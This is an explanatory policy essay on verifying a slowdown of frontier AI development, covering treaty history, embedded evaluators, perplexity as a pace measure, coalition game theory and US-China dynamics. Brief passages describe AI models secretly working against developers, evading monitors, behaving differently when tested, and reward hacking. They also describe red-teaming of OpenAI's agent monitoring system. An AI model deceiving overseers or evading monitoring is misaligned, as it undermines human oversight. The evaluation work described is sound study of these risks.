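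The rivalry moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no limit on their number, so the navies built many ships of almost exactly that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 set one, with separate quotas for cruisers with large and small guns. Japan then built four cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, which counted as small, and replaced those guns with 8-inch ones once the treaties had lapsed.

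Japan ended the system openly. Its navy had long resented the lower ratio, and in December 1934, as nationalists gained power, the government gave notice that it would leave. The limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan then built battleships of nearly twice the old maximum size, and American intelligence knew about them but underestimated their size and guns. The treaty had still saved its members a great deal of money for more than a decade. Verification could not have preserved it, because checking whether a member is complying does not make that member want to stay.

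The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned the development and production of biological weapons since 1975, had no inspectors either, although germs are much easier to hide than battleships. A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time it joined the treaty, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

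In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, which was part of the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. So without inspections, the Soviets could cheat easily but had no proof that the Americans were complying.

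Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would endanger the secrets of its biodefence work and its drug companies and still miss determined cheats.

A large AI data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but its purpose is as hard to judge from outside as that of a laboratory growing bacteria, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

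### What a pacing agreement would have to observe

An agreement to slow down could limit several things, and outsiders can see some of them much better than others.

| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Data centres, their power supply and some chip purchases | How much of the computing power goes into training |
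| Capabilities of models in internal use | What the company chooses to report | How many such models exist and what they can do |
| Share of research done by AI | The company's own estimate | The records behind the estimate |
| Releases | The date, and the model's abilities once people test it | How long the company has had the model, and whether it has a better one |

Model releases are the easiest to observe but the least informative about automated research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could argue that one model was an unusual jump and that progress had otherwise not sped up. That argument doesn't hold once the internal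 models are included.

Anthropic has started to publish figures on the share of its research done by AI. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development since August and contributed to more than 90 percent. The share therefore depends heavily on whether it counts all the work AI contributes to or only the work it leads. If an agreement limited the work that AI "leads", a company could comply by naming a human leader for each project and changing little else.

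The company also estimated that, during one week in July, safety work used 6 percent of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development. A pacing agreement could set a minimum for this share, but developers would first have to agree on what counts as safety work, since much of it also improves the product.

### Evaluators inside the company

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could ease the trade-off by seeing a state's secrets and reporting only whether it complies. Both sides would have to trust this monitor to report cheating and to keep everything else to itself. That trust can be misplaced, as it was when the CIA infiltrated the international inspection teams in Iraq.

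Embedded evaluators could do this job among AI developers. Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any promise about pace and cites the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners have to work inside it to notice danger in time. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect.

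Bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change what it does. American national banks pay fees that fund the agency examining them, but they do not pick their examiners. AI companies choose their evaluators, and those evaluators cannot stop a training run. Legal powers do not guarantee that problems get fixed, however. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found many of its weaknesses before it failed in 2023, but were slow to make the bank fix them.

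Anthropic announced its terms for access by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share design details when the stakes justify it.

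Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Information for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain details |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as at the second level |

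At the second and third levels, evaluators can publicly object to a deletion without revealing what Anthropic removed. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after publicly supporting evaluators' independence. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and what they published.

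The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. This would protect trade secrets but make a restraint agreement harder to check, because somebody has to compare the parties. METR already separates its team at Anthropic from its other staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. It will see unreleased models, saved versions from different stages of training, and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but it cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees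 unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

The Accord allows developers to pay their auditors, but METR is less dependent on developers than a paid auditor would be. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. It still depends on the companies for access, and a company that disliked its findings could decline to invite it back.

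Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and he thinks the number of evaluators should grow as models become more capable (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

### What outsiders have found so far

METR has been willing to contradict the companies that host it. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey of staff. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

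On 5 November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR published its work most relevant to a pacing agreement. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. It also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it.

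Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace midway through METR's investigation. He may have been sincere, since the acceleration had been building for a year and Anthropic later delayed a training run. Still, the finding shows that a company's statements about pace are a poor substitute for measurement. The public learned of the doubling about a year after it began, a delay long enough to weaken many agreements.

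Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company removed the details because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could have helped other developers speed up as well.

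The second reason is a serious problem for verification in AI. A missile inspector who leaks a design helps one rival, but a report that explains exactly why a developer is advancing so fast could make the whole field more dangerous. This reason is also convenient for a company that wants to protect its lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered. Still, the most important number became public while the methods behind it stayed secret. The missile sensor worked in much the same way, but both governments could inspect it, whereas Anthropic's rivals must rely on METR's account.

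### Perplexity as a common measure

Evaluators at different companies need a common measure for their reports to support a shared limit. But ordinary tests become useless once models master them. Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. A model cannot legitimately score much above 93 percent, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

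Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an alternative in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pre-training, language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text they have not seen, and a lower score is better. It equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

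Suppose a passage has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its perplexity is

(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25)^(−1/4) ≈ 2.83

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. With natural logarithms, the two models have losses of 1.04 and 0.69.

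On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to have better monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, before they pass a first limit.

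Pachocki argues mainly that perplexity has remained informative while other tests have fallen out of use. Perplexity also applies no matter how much of the research AI does. A loss figure reveals less than a description of how a company achieved it, although OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its scores showed competitors more clearly where it stood.

He admits that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different training and test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It misses improvements made after pre-training, including step-by-step reasoning. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Small gains near that floor could therefore bring large jumps in ability.

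The first weakness is serious because OpenAI calculated its published scores on internal code, which rivals cannot use to repeat the test. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable.

### How a bad measure invites evasion

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the loss curves of successive Claude models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that limiting loss alone would miss much of the danger, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

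| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, is misleading for a similar reason. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates had usually been too high. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a limit on that growth would have missed it. Suppose that every year, better methods triple what each unit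 of computing power can achieve. After two years, a company that kept its training compute constant would have gained as much as one that increased it ninefold with the old methods.

Kaplan also cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A company could manipulate perplexity in several ways. If a model's total loss on a passage is 20, splitting the passage into 25 tokens gives an average loss of 0.8, while splitting it into 20 longer tokens gives 1.0. The company would appear further from the limit with the longer tokens, although its model predicted the passage equally well. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, but a company could still leave some kinds of text out of the training data so that its model did worse on the official test.

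Just as the navies turned to cruisers, developers under a limit on pre-training would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would still allow. This would be the most worrying response, because it could push companies towards a more dangerous way of building the same capabilities. Kaplan warned that badly designed rewards in reinforcement learning can teach agents to chase high scores or pursue goals their developers did not intend.

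Kaplan objects to Pachocki's measure, loss, but accepts that models with stronger pre-training can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down for people to monitor. Two models with equal capability scores could therefore differ in how easy they are to oversee, and loss may still help show which one needs more caution.

Kaplan would combine several checks: capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and embedded evaluators. He also supports a waiting period, like Amodei's, before developers use a new model to help build the next one. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once, but capability tests have loopholes too. A developer could test a model without its best tools, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

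Anthropic's preferred measure is also no easier for a rival to reproduce than OpenAI's. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index relies mostly on internal tests, and its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public version. An evaluator could get around this by running the same secret tests on each company's own computers and publishing only the scores. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot close to this arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot assessed the risk from misbehaving AI agents, not the pace of development, but it showed that four competitors would let the same outsider examine unreleased models.

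## What happens when some developers stay outside?

Four competitors have let the same outside evaluator examine their unreleased models, but such checks cover only the developers that accept them. Chinese companies, start-ups and firms that dislike an agreement can carry on as before, and some may benefit from the others' restraint.

### Why voluntary coalitions tend to stay small

Economists have studied this problem in environmental treaties. A country that stays out of a climate treaty avoids the cost of cutting its emissions but still benefits from the members' cuts. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asked how many countries will join anyway when nobody can force them to.

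In a simple version of his model, each country that cooperates bears a cost c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit d. If z countries cooperate, each of them gets dz − c, while an outsider gets dz. No country would cooperate alone, because c is larger than d. Treaty members decide together whether to cooperate, and they do so only if dz is at least c. The treaty is stable at the smallest size that meets this condition, because if any member left, the rest would stop cooperating. A larger treaty would survive one departure, so each member would do better by leaving.

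Suppose there are ten countries and d is 2. If cooperating costs 5, only three countries join. Each gains 1 and each outsider gains 6, although each of the ten would gain 15 if they all joined. If cooperating costs 19, all ten join, but each gains only 1. Barrett finds the same pattern more generally, with nearly every country joining only when the total gains are small. Karp and Simon point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (2012) that the consensus about small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas, so it may not always hold.

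AI differs from this model because an outsider may gain a lead over the members as well as a free ride on their restraint. The members' restraint may also achieve little if an outsider builds the dangerous system instead. The table extends the example by adding a loss for each member if any developer stays outside.

| Cost of cooperating | Extra loss to each member if anyone stays outside | Countries that join | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider |
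|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 19 | 0 | 10 | 1 | No outsiders |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10, plus the value of the lead |
| 5 | 14 | 10 | 15 | No outsiders |

In the last row, a treaty without all ten countries is worthless to its members. Each country knows that leaving would restart the race, so all ten have a reason to stay. The danger of another country gaining a lead, if great enough, can therefore sustain a complete agreement, as in an assurance game with many players. But a single country can prevent the agreement by refusing to join, and the threat of a renewed race deters departures only if the other countries would notice one before it produced a decisive lead.

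### The lead as a budget

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, describes two ways a developer can hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", slowing down only while it stays ahead, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Amodei applies the first idea to whole countries when he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

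On this view, developers can delay their progress by as much as their lead before others catch up. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts 14 months. In that time they make seven months' worth of normal progress, so they reach that point seven months later than they would have at full speed. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 28 months, but the total delay would still be seven months.

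The size of the budget depends on how one measures it. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones on dozens of tests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of seven months from the research group Epoch AI. ChinaTalk adds two months to that figure because Epoch AI dates models by their public release, and American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Comparisons of open and closed models overlap with these figures, because most of China's leading developers release their models' weights.

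| Comparison | Estimated gap | How long the lead lasts at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models (TechCentral.ie) | 4 months | 8 months |
| Chinese and American models on many tests (80,000 Hours) | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Chinese and American models by release date (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 14 months |
| The same, adjusted for unreleased models (ChinaTalk) | 9 months | 18 months |
| Chinese and American models (Amodei) | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 24 months |

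Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety work. The United States' lead would allow even one year only if it were at the top of his range, and taking that year would use up the entire lead.

### Copying and theft

The calculation assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. ChinaTalk argues that it does, and compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. These developers can train on the answers of American models (called distillation), buy training data cheaply once it is a few months old, and read published research. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that America's advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this in half.

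If followers learn from the leader's models, slowing the leader also slows them. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, their competitors would have to wait six more months to learn from it, and the true gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or on automated research would cost the United States part of its lead, but probably not all of it. *America First* makes a similar argument for coordination among American companies alone, but admits that the argument is speculative and proposes measuring how much foreign models depend on American ones.

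The estimate for distillation rests on little evidence, and the benefit may be shrinking. Anthropic reports early signs that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Delaying releases protects the lead best, but it does not slow automated research inside a company, which was the main worry in the July statement.

If a rival steals the weights of an American company's best model, a seven-month lead could shrink to roughly zero overnight, and a company that has already slowed down would have no lead left to give up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, regards the American lead as illusory for this reason unless security improves. He sees this as an argument for slowing down, because companies could use the time to protect their models.

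### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the United States had to beat China and that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax". Sacks, who had just dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves, has also argued, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

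People who think AI is dangerous can still accept the best case for their position. Amodei himself argues that Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily. If he is right, an American slowdown that lasts longer than the American lead would delay the dangerous technology only briefly, and a rival would then control it.

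Parrack replies that the lead in computing power matters more, and he puts the American advantage there at about nine to one. (80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk put it at about 16 to one.) A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one. He estimates that this would make its research 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. The American laboratory could then match the Chinese one's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. The United States could also run far more copies of its models than China could.

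This argument is stronger for the country than for any one company. If China pooled its chips in a single project while American companies stayed separate, much of the advantage in research would disappear. Parrack's claim that a company might lose no time by slowing down is also uncertain. He points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, but a slower company can have accidents too.

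Others argue that racing endangers the leader as well. In an example by Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country should rush if its rival will, because that lowers the risk of extinction and improves the outcome if humanity survives. But if the rival holds back, restraint can be better. If the country values its own victory at 1 and extinction at 0, rushing is worth 0.5, while restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a world the two countries shape together. Restraint is therefore better if that shared world is worth more than about 56 percent of victory.

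Carlsmith warns that a government which assumes its rival will race can cause the rival to do so. But he also worries about giving an advantage to authoritarian states, and notes that the example does not hold if one side does not believe in the danger.

A large American lead could also provoke a conflict. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that China might see such a lead as a sign that its time to act was running out, and cites a 2025 warning that Beijing could act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. He also questions how a small lead in models would become military dominance, since drones require factories, minerals and trained soldiers. If it usually wouldn't, a month of delay would do much less harm than Sacks suggests.

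### How China responded

In his September essay, Amodei asked Beijing to cooperate while also asking Washington to restrict Beijing. He wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He hoped this would "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

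Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In an editorial quoted by Mint, the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the plan a hypocritical "silent AI Cold War". Industry commentator Xiang Ligang told the paper that Amodei contradicted himself by seeking China's cooperation while trying to hold it back, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

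Xiang has a point, because a Chinese official who read the essay could reasonably conclude that a slower American pace was meant to last only as long as China stayed behind. But the Chinese government does not dismiss the danger. Mint reports that China's internet regulator updated its AI safety framework to stress the need to monitor whether AI could escape human control. Chinese AI executives, though, have generally not called for a slowdown.

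Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Washington later that month. Beforehand, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. On 25 September the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day.

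Neither Washington nor Beijing promised to slow down. The channel between them could still matter if it carries detailed evidence about accidents. The New Indian Express stresses that in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a trailing state stops racing because its fear of disaster grows, not because it runs short of chips. Reports of American models escaping control might increase that fear, but Beijing would have to believe them, and it might suspect Washington of exaggerating to slow China down.

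### Outsiders at home

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord. This matters little for now, because the Accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. If its signatories agreed on a limit, either company could use its money and data centres to catch up. The signatories would then face the same budget problem as the United States, but with a rival that can hire their staff.

A new entrant is harder to plan for because nobody knows who it will be. A slowdown could help create one if researchers who want to go faster leave and find investors. Exemptions for small companies add to this risk. Rules that apply only above a certain revenue, like the heaviest duties in California's law, can miss a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model before it has many customers. A threshold based on capability would cover that start-up if someone tested its model in time.

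Developers that release their models' weights create a different problem, because they can't take them back. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it or add safeguards. Once people have downloaded an open model, they can remove its safeguards and keep using it even if its developer later joins an agreement. An open model from China can also give an American start-up a starting point that no American developer would sell it. A limit on future releases would still help, because each new open model raises the capability available to everyone outside the agreement.

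### Export controls and a law for everyone

Export controls could make the budget last longer by slowing the outsiders. If a chip shortage cut Chinese developers to 80 percent of their normal speed, American developers could also slow to 80 percent and keep their lead indefinitely. So far, Chinese companies have had far fewer chips than American ones, yet they have stayed within months of the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation.

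Export controls also give China little reason to join an agreement if the controls would stay in place afterwards. Barrett credits trade sanctions with keeping countries in the Montreal Protocol. Those sanctions applied to countries outside the treaty, so a country could escape them by joining. In November, Amodei argued for pursuing coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Keeping the controls protects the lead, but it gives up the chance to offer access to chips as a reward for joining. Relaxing them would also be risky, because China could leave the agreement and keep the chips.

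An American law would solve most of the problem at home, because a company can't opt out of a statute and still operate in the country, whereas a state can refuse to join a treaty. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint. He thinks it is reasonable to demand that AI companies provide safety evidence at least as detailed as that required for nuclear power or commercial flight. Barrett cautions against applying his theory directly to companies, because courts can enforce their lawful contracts.

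But a law cannot bind developers abroad, and by slowing every American company at once, it would use up the national lead faster than one company's pause would. Such a law would be easiest to sustain if it slowed development only modestly, or if lawmakers could loosen it when a foreign competitor came close. However, a careless competitor could trigger that loosening, just as a careless rival can trigger OpenAI's escape clause.

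### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most ambitious remedy would cover every country. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would bring in other states with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and put pressure on those that refused. The draft has four main parts:

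| Part of the treaty | Rule |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | A ban above 10²⁴ operations |
| Medium training runs | Approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations |
| Chips | Monitored facilities for any group more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Research | A ban on work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify |

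The limits are severe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum. A fixed limit would weaken as methods improved. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, a permitted run could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but research is much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre. The plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers to help them find it.

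In Barrett's terms, the treaty requires deep cooperation and nearly universal membership, a combination that countries rarely sustain without strong penalties for outsiders. Scher and colleagues include such penalties, ranging from economic sanctions to disrupting a dangerous project. Disrupting a major power's project could start a war. They also acknowledge that governments lack the political will for the treaty and that the United States would give up its lead under it. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable.

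The halt might need to last for decades, and Carlsmith doubts that countries could sustain it that long. Leaders change, more countries become able to build AI, and research is hard to police. He prefers rules that let development proceed in stages as safety improves. He also wants limits on whoever enforces the rules, because a body powerful enough to stop AI development everywhere could itself become dangerous.

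### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The last remedy is the pact that Stafford and Trager (2022) describe in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard does no research of its own. If either side breaks the bargain, both start racing.

One of their examples shows why the size of the gap matters. Even a distant laggard would otherwise keep racing, and the leader starts one, two or three discoveries ahead:

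| Gap | Would the leader keep the bargain? | Would the laggard keep the bargain? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Yes | No, it has too good a chance of winning |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | No, it has too little to fear from a race | Yes |

These units do not correspond to months, so the model can't show whether a seven-month gap is suitable.

The bargain can work even if neither side can fully verify what the other does. The laggard has already accepted that the leader will reach the most powerful technology first, so it loses little if the leader hides some progress. The leader can tolerate small-scale cheating, and a large secret project would probably require hiring and purchases that the leader could see. Stafford and Trager compare this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with civilian nuclear power if they give up nuclear weapons.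 About 40 countries could build them, but only nine have, though military alliances also help explain why.

China would have to accept second place in return for help that Washington could withdraw, and Washington would have to share technology that its export controls are meant to keep from China. A laggard that can copy or steal the leader's discoveries also has little reason to give up anything for them, so the leader would need better security first. And because the bargain restrains only the laggard, the leader's own development becomes safer only if the leader uses the reduced competition to slow down.

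The two countries could start by sharing safety methods and information about accidents, which are less useful to a military rival. Sharing these would do some good even if the bargain later collapsed. But a laggard would gain less from these than from a more capable model, so it would probably agree to less restraint in return.
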